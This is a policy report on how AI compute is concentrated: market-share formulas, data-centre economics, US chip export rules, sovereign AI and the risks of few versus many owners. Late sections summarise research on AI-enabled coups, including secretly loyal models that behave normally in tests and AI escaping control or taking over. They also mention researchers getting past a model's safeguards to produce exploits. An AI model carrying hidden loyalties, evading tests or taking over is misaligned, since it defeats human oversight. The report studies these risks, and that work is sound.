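OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Whether they come to dominate it depends on how fast they grow relative to everyone else. If their compute multiplies by g each year and the world's total by G, their share after t years is

s(t) = s0 × (g/G)^t

where s0 is the share at the start. The formula simply divides the leaders' growth by the world's. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's roughly tripled in 2025, so Epoch AI used g = 4 and G = 3 as an illustration. Starting from 20%, the two leaders would have 20% × (4/3)^2.5, or about 41%, after two and a half years, and 84% after five.

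The result is sensitive to the inputs, as a few variations show.

| Starting share | Leaders' yearly growth | World's yearly growth | After 2.5 years | After 5 years | Formula reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4× | 3× | 41% | 84% | 5.6 years |
| 15% | 4× | 3× | 31% | 63% | 6.6 years |
| 20% | 3.5× | 3× | 29% | 43% | 10.4 years |

No one can own more than all the compute in the world, so the first calculation becomes impossible after 5.6 years. In practice it would fail sooner. If the world has 100 units of compute and the leaders use 67, then a year later the world has 300 and the leaders have about 267, which leaves 33 for everybody else, the same as before. Beyond that point, the leaders could keep quadrupling their compute only if the rest of the world had less each year. Google and Meta would have to hand over chips they use for their own models and adverts, and universities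 would have to give up theirs.

The leaders would probably slow down before then for lack of money or chips. Once they used nearly all the world's compute, their own compute could grow no faster than the total. To quadruple that total every year, companies would have to more than double their spending each year, even with cheaper chips. Starting from about $1 trillion in 2027, spending would pass $8 trillion in 2030, or roughly 7% of what the world economy produces today. Hyperscalers already devote most of their operating profits to capital spending. Epoch AI concludes that growth on this scale would be feasible only if AI began to speed up the economy dramatically.

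*到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*, a short item from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, expects Anthropic and OpenAI to control most usable AI compute by 2028. He assumes that the world adds 30 gigawatts of capacity in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028, and that the two companies take half of the additions by the end of 2027. New chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation, so older chips soon make up little of the total. But taking half of all new chips would only bring the two companies close to half of the total. To reach a majority, they would need more than half of the 2028 additions, which other large buyers will also want.

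### The value of a year

The need for electricity and planning permission could slow the leaders too, and it helps determine which countries get the data centres. In *The Compute Coalition* (2026), Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and their co-author Teddy Tawil built a financial model of data centres in different countries. The model covers construction, equipment, running costs, revenue, taxes and the time before a site can open.

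One estimate is that opening a year late would cost a 100-megawatt data centre in the United States more than $500 million over its lifetime, or more than 5% of its total value. Doubling electricity prices would cost less. Removing typical state tax breaks would cost about 60% as much as the delay, and moderate tariffs on servers about a third as much. Most of the capital goes on chips and other computing equipment, which cost much the same everywhere, so cheap land or labour makes little difference.

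The United States and the United Arab Emirates top the ranking, mainly because large projects move fastest there, and Germany comes last. A one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, while building a year faster would raise India from fifth to second. For a country that wants to host data centres, quicker grid connections may therefore be worth more than a subsidy. A company can also get power sooner by paying for its own supply, but only if it has a lot of capital. Anthropic has already arranged for dedicated power plants.

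The estimate is for an illustrative American site, and it depends on how much customers will pay for compute when the site opens. Opening sooner is worth so much partly because compute is scarce now. In a glut, opening a year earlier would be worth less, and a company that had rushed to build could regret it.

### When owning compute pays

Economists use "rent" for the income an owner receives because something is scarce, beyond what it takes to keep it in use. Chip owners in 2026 appear to be earning rents, since the price of renting chips has risen even though new chips keep getting cheaper for the work they do. Whether this lasts depends on demand and the number of chips.

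Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, compares two theoretical cases. In the first, companies combine a fixed stock of compute K with other resources Z to produce an amount of AI services X:

X = A × K^η × Z^(1−η)

Here A measures productivity, and η, between 0 and 1, measures how important compute is. If people want only a fixed amount of X, better technology lets companies produce it with less Z. In a competitive market the rent on compute is η/(1−η) × Z, so it shrinks too. The number of chips stays the same, but demand for them falls. With η at one half, doubling A cuts the rent to a quarter.

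In the second case, compute sets a hard limit on output, and people want more than that. They bid against each other for the available capacity, so its owners keep earning a rent even as other costs fall towards zero. In Song's simulations, the rent fell from 64 to almost nothing in the first case and rose from 446 to 607 in the second. These figures are in arbitrary units and illustrate the theory; they are not measurements of the market.

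The second case is closer to conditions in 2026, but the data-centre owner doesn't necessarily keep the rent. If memory is the scarcest input, SK Hynix or Samsung can take part of the rent by raising memory prices. A grid connection can also become more valuable than the chips it would power. Song assumes competitive prices, but a dominant company might be able to charge more than its costs even when chips are idle.

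### Cheaper chips, better methods and new clouds

AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. At this rate, a university with a constant budget could buy 3.7 times as much compute after five years. It could then do things that only a large company could do before, but it would fall further behind the leaders, who get the same improvement and also spend more each year. Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that compute for the leading models grew 4.1-fold a year while spending on it grew 3.1-fold. Most of the growth in compute came from bigger budgets, and the rest came from cheaper hardware.

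More efficient algorithms have a similar effect. They let followers match last year's best model at a fraction of its original cost. Followers can also train their models on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation. But the leaders use efficient algorithms too, and can run them on more chips. How much the market spreads out among more companies depends on what customers want. If last year's model is good enough for most office work, a lead of a few months brings in little money. The same lead is worth much more in cybersecurity or programming, where the best model may do a job that the second-best can't.

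Lower costs don't necessarily relieve the shortage of compute. If the price of an answer halves and people ask three times as many questions, total spending rises by half. Song calls this demand rebound. Chip rental prices rose during 2026, which is consistent with a rebound but doesn't show how much of the new demand came from lower prices per answer and how much from better models.

New cloud companies add owners of computing power, but this may not do much to spread access. CoreWeave increased its revenue by 168% in a year, to $3.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, however, and much of its growth has added capacity for these leaders rather than for their competitors. CoreWeave also depends on borrowed money. It lost $709 million that quarter and had debts of an estimated $51 billion to $66 billion, against more than $132 billion in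 unfulfilled orders, according to *AI股全倒 CoreWeave重挫76%* (林, 2026).

A company in this position is vulnerable if its largest customers change their plans. CoreWeave's shares fell 11% on 30 October after Microsoft and Alphabet gave unexpected signals about spending (Moadel, 2026, *CoreWeave Sinks 11%, Nebius Tumbles 9%*).

### What a bust would do

The worst day came the following week, after voters in the American midterm elections had backed limits on data centres. The S&P 500 index of large American companies fell 4.4%, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reported that the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default had reached a record. UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the data-centre capacity expected in the United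 States in 2028.

By 19 November CoreWeave's shares were 76% below their peak, Oracle's 68% and Nvidia's 39%. 林 observed that shares fell further the more a company owed and the more directly it depended on AI investment. Oracle's fall shows that hyperscalers suffered as well as small firms. Deutscher (2026) reported in *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher* that infrastructure shares were still falling on 25 November while Anthropic's rose, possibly because Anthropic rents most of its compute and would benefit from lower prices. A single day's trading is weak evidence for this, however. Falling share prices affect concentration only when companies cancel orders, have to sell or can no longer borrow.

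American railways suggest that an investment bust can concentrate ownership. Investment in them reached nearly 5% of GDP in the early 1870s, according to Fortune (2026), and the country went through three railway booms and busts between 1869 and 1896. The tracks remained after many of their owners failed. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* notes that J.P. Morgan's syndicate reorganised bankrupt lines and that by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the network. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (Wheeler, 2026), Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, warns that this could happen again, with dominant companies absorbing weaker rivals unless regulators act first.

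In a bust, a hyperscaler with other profitable businesses could wait for prices to recover or buy a failed competitor's data centres. This advantage is smaller than it was a few years ago, now that AI spending takes up most of the hyperscalers' operating profits. A bust could also hurt developers that rely on new investment from their cloud suppliers. In *After the AI Bubble Crashes*, the economist Baker (2026) expects this circular financing to unravel, which would reveal who had been bearing the losses.

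Access to AI could improve even as ownership became more concentrated. Cloud companies with idle chips would have to lower their prices, and a university or start-up could rent capacity it couldn't afford in 2026. Baker points out that China's index of AI companies fell by 40% while Chinese models were gaining users around the world, so a collapse in share prices needn't stop a technology from spreading. The benefit might be brief, however. A railway track lasts for decades, but if chips continue to improve by 30% a year, a five-year-old chip will do only about a quarter as much work per dollar of its original price as a new one. People could keep using open-weight models after the developer went bankrupt, but somebody else would have to pay for the next version.

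## What governments do to spread or hold back compute

A company that can afford AI chips and is near the front of the queue for them may still need a government's permission to buy them. The United States has the most influence over who gets that permission, because American firms design most of the chips. In November 2026 it tightened its restrictions on some foreign buyers and, within days, chose companies to promote American AI to other foreign buyers. China is building up its own chip industry, and dozens of other governments are paying for domestic data centres, many of which use Nvidia hardware.

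### How a chip export control works

An export control requires a seller to get a licence before sending a listed item abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Department of Commerce, writes the list and decides on applications.

TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so a chip bound for Jakarta may never enter the United States. American law covers it anyway under the foreign direct product rule, which applies to certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology or software.

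Whether the chip needs a licence depends first on its speed. Regulators measure this as total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak rate in trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. The strictest category starts at 4,800, just low enough to include the A100 of 2020. It also includes chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if they have high performance for their area, since buyers could otherwise combine many small chips. Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers with a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold in the next category down. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence for the H20 as well.

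The seller must also check where the chip is going and who owns the buyer. The tightest rules apply to Macau and to a list of countries under American arms embargoes, including China. Since October 2023 they have also applied to companies headquartered in those places, wherever they operate, so the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese firm can't simply order the chips.

When a chip sale requires a licence, officials may presume that they will approve the application, judge each case separately, or presume that they will refuse. A presumption of refusal effectively cuts a country off, even though no regulation formally bans the sale. The controls still apply after delivery, because an owner may need another licence to resell the chips or move them to a new user.

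These controls have held back China's hardware more than its models, the best of which are only months behind the frontier.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

Until 2025 most of the world could buy AI chips without an American licence. In its last week in office, the Biden administration published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have required a licence for every country, with exceptions. Officials wanted to stop Chinese companies from buying chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. They also accepted that much of the benefit of AI would be lost if trustworthy foreign companies couldn't get large numbers of chips.

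The rule divided the world into three groups, which people soon called tiers. The first tier was the United States and 18 allies: 12 countries in western and northern Europe, along with Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based there could generally buy chips without a licence if they certified that they would meet certain conditions. The third tier was the arms-embargoed countries and Macau, for which officials would refuse licences by default. Everyone else, including India, Brazil, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, was in the second tier and faced limits on the quantity of chips they could buy.

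| Second-tier buyers | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer, per year, without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| One country under ordinary licences, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same country, if its government gave security assurances | Up to 1,580 million | 100,000 |
| One approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same company, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

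An ordinary country's three-year allowance was a sixth of the capacity of Colossus 1, a single American data centre. A company could get much more by becoming a "validated end user", which required strict security measures and a demanding application. Officials set the limits for these companies about 12 months behind the cluster size they expected developers to need for the most advanced models, so the second tier could have large data centres but not the largest.

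Companies from first-tier countries could apply for permission to build almost anywhere outside the third tier. They had to keep at least 75% of their AI compute in first-tier countries and could put no more than 7% in any one country outside them. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. Google has roughly 5 million H100e, so with this permission it could have installed 350,000 in India, seven times as much compute as all buyers there could have imported under ordinary licences over three years. This would have brought more compute to second-tier countries, but the rule favoured American owners.

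The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it did not restrict open-weight models or API access. It would have caused serious problems for an Indian company that wanted to train a frontier model in India, though a student in Lucknow would not have noticed it.

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and American allies and partners, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The caps never took effect, so nobody knows how many countries would have reached them. But the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and companies could not be sure which parts still mattered.

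### The rules since November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the formal repeal on 19 November 2026 as part of *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a new rule with no worldwide caps. The rule deals mainly with a gap in the older controls, which covered shipping a chip to a Chinese company but not renting it one. The bureau had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer could therefore legally train a model in Malaysia on Nvidia chips that it could not have imported.

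Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country with more than 12 million TPP, the equivalent of about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one. Officials will judge applications case by case. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days or risk losing access to future exports. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts, so a Chinese online shop can still rent chips abroad to recommend products to its customers.

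The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion to China. American companies, including their foreign subsidiaries, are exempt if the exporter files reports. Microsoft could therefore expand in Kuala Lumpur without the licence that a Malaysian cloud company would need for the same chips. The rule matters particularly in Brazil, the only South American country where the Oxford researchers found AI chips for rent, because it makes it harder for local competitors to start while leaving American cloud companies largely free to grow.

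A data centre can avoid the remote-access licence by turning away large Chinese customers, but it must first find out who directly or indirectly owns its customers. A large provider can spread the cost of these checks over many sites. The law firm Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the compute they provide to companies from embargoed countries.

The US government also promotes AI exports. The Department of Commerce has chosen 33 groups of companies for its export programme, which offers them priority in export reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which an executive order has substituted for "AI" in official language.) Only 19 companies anchor all 33 groups, including Microsoft, IBM and Snowflake, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among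 Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* (2026). Applications for specific overseas deals opened on 30 November, as Sina's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026) reports. In August, the State Department launched a scheme to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, described in PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

The export programme could spread access if it helped a country get a data centre that no company would otherwise have built there. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn against using it to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. Microsoft needs little government help to find customers in Germany or Japan. A faster licence would help more in Brazil or Indonesia, though partly because it would shorten a delay that Washington has just introduced.

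### China's chips and China's offers

China's policy works mainly through investment and purchasing. In 2024 the government set up the third phase of its national semiconductor fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). Reuters reported in November 2025 that officials had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Sites less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them.

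An American export control limits which chips Chinese companies can buy, and a Chinese purchasing ban limits them further. Together they leave Chinese developers with less compute in the short run, but the ban also guarantees Huawei customers. If those sales pay for better factories, other countries may eventually have a second source of advanced chips. Huawei is still far from supplying them, since Chinese customers want far more chips than it can make.

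This shortage also limits what Beijing can offer abroad. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, with more than 140 co-sponsors. Two months later China published an action plan promising ten training programmes by the end of 2025, and it has since proposed an international AI organisation based in Shanghai. The resolution and the plan offer training and cooperation but don't commit China to supplying any particular number of chips.

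Richardson and colleagues found that Chinese companies' data centres abroad were mostly in Africa and parts of South Asia, in countries such as Ghana, Zambia, Senegal and Bangladesh. Of the investment they could link to an American or Chinese operator, all was Chinese in eight countries and all was American in 26. But Chinese operators accounted for almost none of the investment in projects described as being for AI. The data stop in September 2024 and probably miss some Chinese projects for lack of public information. Even so, China seems to have been exporting ordinary data centres rather than the means of training large models.

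### Sovereign AI

Many governments would rather not depend on either country. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, tracks "sovereign AI" projects, which it defines as government-backed initiatives that serve national strategic interests and put substantial public money into domestic compute, models or data. The August 2026 update of CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* lists 185. About 59% involve infrastructure, 32% models and 9% data. Governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first three months of 2026 than in all of 2024.

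Spending is much more concentrated than the projects are. Ten countries account for about 90% of disclosed spending, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds. Outside the top ten, a country's disclosed total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. Abu Dhabi's sovereign AI cloud has a budget of $3.54 billion, while the University of Cape Town has a grant of about $4.2 million for a shared facility that is meant to serve 100 users in its first year and 300 by its third.

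These totals are a poor guide to the number of chips. CNAS adds together announced plans, signed contracts and money already spent, because its sources don't reliably distinguish them. The entry for Abu Dhabi lists "more than 4,000" of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If the true number is close to that, the budget is nearly $900,000 per chip, so most of it presumably pays for other things.

Many of these projects also depend on American companies. More than three-fifths disclose at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those, or about half of all the projects, have an American one. Nvidia supplies chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects, and Oracle provides the cloud in Abu Dhabi. Governments that build on existing models mostly choose foreign ones too. Of the 25 projects that disclose their base model, 14 use Meta's Llama. This reliance may be starting to change, as the share of projects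 with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between April and August.

With government support, a group led by the South Korean phone company SK Telecom trained A.X K1, a large Korean-language model, from scratch, partly to reduce reliance on foreign proprietary models. Training used at most 1,536 Nvidia H200s for about 73 days. An H200 has the same peak rate as an H100, so this was about 0.5% of the capacity of Colossus 1. Anyone may download the weights and use them commercially, and no foreign company can withdraw them. But the next version will need more chips, and the developers will have to buy those from Nvidia or find a substitute. CNAS concludes that a national data centre makes a country less dependent on American clouds but newly dependent on American hardware.

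How governments share out the computing time also matters, and public programmes do this in very different ways.

### Foreign law on home soil

A state normally has authority over what happens on its territory, so a data centre in Paris is subject to French law. But international law also recognises a state's authority over its own nationals, including its companies, when they act abroad. If Amazon runs the data centre, the United States can claim authority too. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, an American court can order a provider to hand over data it controls, even if the data are stored in another country. China has passed comparable laws for its own companies.

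To estimate how much computing power this affects, Richardson and colleagues looked for data centres outside the United States. In mid-2024 they asked an AI search engine the same question about domestic computing projects in each of 193 countries, then checked the sources by hand and searched further where the tool found nothing clear. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion. For each project, they tried to identify the operator, meaning the company that ran the site or provided the cloud service.

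| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% |
| Domestic, outside the US and China | 10% | 11% |
| Other foreign | 12% | Close to zero |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% |

American companies operate fewer than one in five of the projects, but theirs tend to be more expensive. Their share of investment rises to 56% for AI projects.

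The American share of investment could be anywhere from 48%, if none of the unidentified group is American, to 84%, if all of it is. The researchers point out that planned data centres often haven't announced an operator, and that American companies account for about 75% of the investment whose operator is known. The American share of the rest could easily be lower, because the researchers began with a list of famous cloud companies and news reports are more likely to mention Microsoft than a small local firm.

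They also estimate how much of the world's data-centre capacity American law could reach. About 54% is in the United States. If American companies operate 48% of the remaining 46%, the total is

54% + (46% × 48%) = 76%

This estimate is a rough guess because it uses money as a proxy for computing power and extrapolates from a sample of announced projects to all data centres outside the United States. A legal claim also does not guarantee control, because the host government can order the same company to do the opposite. The outcome then depends on which government the company fears more, or on an agreement between the two governments.

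Replacing Amazon with a domestic operator removes one American claim on a data centre but leaves the one attached to the chips. Every AI project in the sample for which chip information was available used American designs. Under the November 2026 rule, a data centre that starts renting more than about 760 H100s to a Chinese company may need an American licence, even if its owner had no part in the original purchase. Kratsios told governments in New Delhi that the data centres American companies built for them would be theirs. They would own the buildings and the machines, but the American government would still have some control over who could use them.

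### Do safety rules protect large companies?

Domestic regulation could also concentrate AI. Opponents of safety laws often argue that only large companies can afford the lawyers and tests these laws require. If compliance cost every developer $5 million a year, a start-up with $20 million in annual revenue would spend 25% of it on compliance. A company that takes in $45 billion a year, as Anthropic was reportedly on course to do in May 2026, would spend about 0.01%.

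There is some evidence that privacy law can favor large technology suppliers. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg followed more than 27,000 websites after the European Union began enforcing its data protection regulation in May 2018. Within a week, the sites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and the market became 17% more concentrated, with Google and Facebook gaining share. The overall effect faded by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising, where regulators paid most attention.

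Some AI regulation covers small firms as well as large ones, but New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers of frontier models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents only if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. A start-up with $20 million in revenue would pay nothing to comply. If compliance cost $5 million, a developer just above the threshold would pay about 1% of its revenue. That might give it a reason to stay below the threshold for a while, but it would hardly stop the developer from competing, since compute would cost it far more.

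The argument therefore seems weak against laws like New York's. It would be stronger against a law that required every developer to get a licence before training a model, because a small company might run out of money while waiting. The American export rule has a somewhat similar effect abroad, since it exempts buyers by nationality rather than size.

A revenue threshold measures how much a company sells, which may have little to do with how dangerous its models are. A new developer with billions from investors and no products yet could train a frontier model and remain exempt.

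## What concentrated AI lets its owners do, and what wider access would risk

A company that owns scarce compute can raise its price, refuse a customer or keep the machines for its own projects. How much power this gives it over other people depends largely on whether they can go elsewhere. Marciniak argues that a company's decisions start to resemble a government's when people need its service, can't easily replace it, can't see how it decides and have nobody to appeal to. A small company that runs a hospital's software could meet more of these conditions than a huge company with many competitors.

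### Prices, research and outside checks

Model developers have so far shown little power to raise prices, because competition has pushed prices down. Chip rental prices rose in early 2026, but a shortage raises prices even when many sellers compete, so the rise isn't evidence that any one owner dictated them. The danger of overcharging grows as it becomes more expensive for customers to switch providers. If it would cost a hospital $2 million to move its records, security procedures and staff training to another cloud, its current provider could add almost that much to the bill before leaving became worthwhile.

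Owners also decide what their computing power is used for. A university group without much compute can study small models or efficient methods, but it may not be able to repeat the experiment behind a developer's claim. Free cloud credits help, though Marciniak warns that they can steer researchers towards topics that suit the provider's platform. A provider's terms of service can restrict which experiments its customers run.

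Even researchers with access to a model depend on its owner to tell them what they are testing. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it at first obscured when the safeguards were active. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether a poor answer comes from a weak model or a safeguard. AI researchers objected, and the company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff", Fortune (2026) reported. The complaint worked within days, but Anthropic had competitors and was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it reasons to respond.

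### Cut-offs and refusals

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using it and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. The order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reported that, according to Amazon's cloud service, Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions". American export controls had mostly covered chips and the tools for making them, but this order also covered subscribers abroad.

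The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every model the company tested, including several much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching this conclusion, but if it is right, the order kept very little from attackers.

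The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter against the Amazon technique and promised to give officials broader early access to future models. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026). Foreign customers took no part in these talks. They could still use Anthropic's older models, which probably limited the damage, but businesses that had built their products on Fable got no warning.

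Governments have already interrupted digital services. *When Governments Pull the Plug* (Christakis, 2025) describes how Microsoft suspended email and office software at Nayara Energy, an Indian company partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned Nayara in July 2025. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services just before a hearing. Adobe announced in 2019 that it would withdraw its software from Venezuela because of an American order, then obtained a licence to continue. Amsterdam Trade Bank was solvent but went bankrupt in 2022 after American and British sanctions on its Russian parent led other banks to block its accounts and many of its digital suppliers to say they could no longer support it.

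Some reported cases are less clear. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that Microsoft had blocked the email of the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor after American sanctions, but Microsoft said it never suspended services to the court. Christakis concluded that sanctions-driven suspensions of core digital services were rare and narrow, but he wrote nine months before an order that covered all foreigners worldwide.

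Companies sometimes refuse customers on their own initiative. In September 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The Guardian had reported that the unit, an intelligence branch called Unit 8200, kept a vast store of intercepted phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Within days of that report the unit appeared to have moved the data, and intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon instead, according to Guardian excerpts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. If Microsoft had been the only supplier, its refusal would have had a much greater effect, and so would a refusal made for worse reasons.

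A developer can refuse to let a government use its models for some purposes, but the government can punish it and look for a more compliant developer. Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. In August 2026 a judge in California ruled that this was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). A month later an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

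### Could a small group use AI to seize power?

Governments also depend on people who can refuse orders. A coup needs soldiers to hold the streets and officials to carry out the new ruler's decrees. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed the same week.

People who seize power have needed many others to cooperate. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this protection against coups, because they predict it will become able to do those people's work, from planning and hacking to running weapons. Anthropic already considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Such a model could do the work of one kind of specialist a plotter might want, but replacing an army would also take large numbers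 of drones or robots.

Compute limits how many AI workers an owner can run at once. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) compares using many AI agents to directing a workforce rather than to using a better tool. On this view, a ruler with enough chips could staff a civil service with AI agents and not depend on officials who might resign.

The AI would also have to be loyal to the plotters. Davidson and his co-authors describe two ways to arrange this. A head of state could openly commission military systems that obey him personally, regardless of the law. Or insiders at a developer could secretly train a model to serve them while it behaves normally in tests, and that model might pass its hidden loyalty to later models it helps build.

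The coup paper also warns of exclusive access, in which a few people control AI so much stronger than everyone else's that nobody can resist it. This seems far from the situation in 2026, when open-weight models were only months behind the frontier. But according to the paper, the gap could widen quickly if AI takes over AI research and each model speeds up work on the next. *AGI and World Government*, an essay from Forethought, the research institute that also published the coup paper, goes further. It argues that in such an "intelligence explosion", the first project to build AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, would determine what happens next for the world. The project might give some of that power back, but only if it chose to. The essay calls part of this scenario speculative.

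For the plot to succeed, courts, legislators, auditors and rival companies must also fail to stop it in time.

These premises depend on concentration to different degrees. Exclusive access depends on it almost entirely. Secret loyalty depends on it partly, because rival developers have the skill and motive to expose tampering, and fewer people could find it if there were only one developer. But a president who already commands the army could demand open loyalty from systems built by any willing supplier, or adapt an open-weight model. Ten more companies with large data centres would do little to prevent that. Limits on military procurement and rules requiring the systems to refuse unlawful orders would do more.

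The argument also assumes that the AI obeys its owner. If AI systems escape human control, it matters less who owns the chips. But the dangers of concentrated power and loss of control may be connected, because a leader who gives AI command of the weapons and dismisses the people who could switch it off also makes it easier for the AI to take over.

### What more owners would risk

The usual remedy for concentrated power is to give more people a share of it, but some AI capabilities are dangerous in anyone's hands. Suppose that each of n organisations holding such a capability has a probability p of causing a disaster in a given year, independently of the others. Then

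chance of at least one disaster = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 0.1%, the chance is 0.5% with five holders, 9.5% with 100 and 63% with 1,000. Publishing a model's weights makes n very large and hard to reduce. But the formula ignores that wider access also helps defenders, who can use the same models to find and fix flaws before attackers do. It also treats all disasters as equally bad, although an owner of half the world's compute could presumably do more harm than a small laboratory.

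Having more developers could also intensify racing. A company that expects a competitor to release a model soon has a reason to skip tests. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that competition can also improve safety, because rivals examine one another's systems and may publish safety research to look more responsible. The paper leaves open which effect would be larger. Regulation could limit racing without reducing the number of developers.

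Wider access would also make AI development harder to stop. If each developer had a 90% chance of agreeing to a proposed halt, three developers would all agree 73% of the time, but 20 would all agree only 12% of the time. A single refusal might lead the others to carry on. The June order against Fable shows how much easier it is to stop a model that one company controls, since Anthropic switched it off worldwide on the day it was told to. If Anthropic had published the weights, the government could not have shut the model down this way. Advocates of both wide access and central control can therefore cite the episode.

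### One project, many projects or shared use

Some people would respond to these risks by putting the most advanced development into one closely supervised project. Merging the leading American developers would concentrate hardware. At the end of 2025 the top five together had about three and a half times as much compute as OpenAI alone, although much of it was serving customers. A project with a long lead could pause for months of safety tests and remain ahead, which a company two months ahead of its nearest rival can't do. It might also be easier to protect from spies, with fewer separate security systems and more government help.

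Forethought's analysis of a single western AI project finds a problem with nearly every step of the case for one. China might respond by merging its own projects, which would leave the West's lead no larger. A government that had built the project to beat China might find it politically harder to pause. A single large project would attract more serious attempts at theft, and if it were big enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than several small ones. Forethought tentatively concludes that centralisation would probably do more harm than good, mainly because of the power it would give the project. It considers safeguards, such as letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, but notes that a government could cancel these more easily than it could abolish competition between independent developers.

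An international project might reduce the risk of one state dominating. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* calls it the best feasible way to govern the transition to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. But the paper presents this view as tentative, and raises the concern that such a project could be more bureaucratic and concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would.

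Zuckerberg's manifesto, as quoted by Goodman, takes the opposite view: "we should distribute it widely and give every person the ability to direct it." He fears that a government with much stronger AI than its citizens have could take away their freedom, and he promises to devote most compute to people's own goals. A supporter of a single supervised project would reply that "every person" includes people who want to attack a hospital's computers. Goodman also objects that Zuckerberg worries about government power but asks the public to trust corporate power. Since his company would gain from the policy he recommends, there is good reason to ask for binding terms, though not to dismiss the policy.

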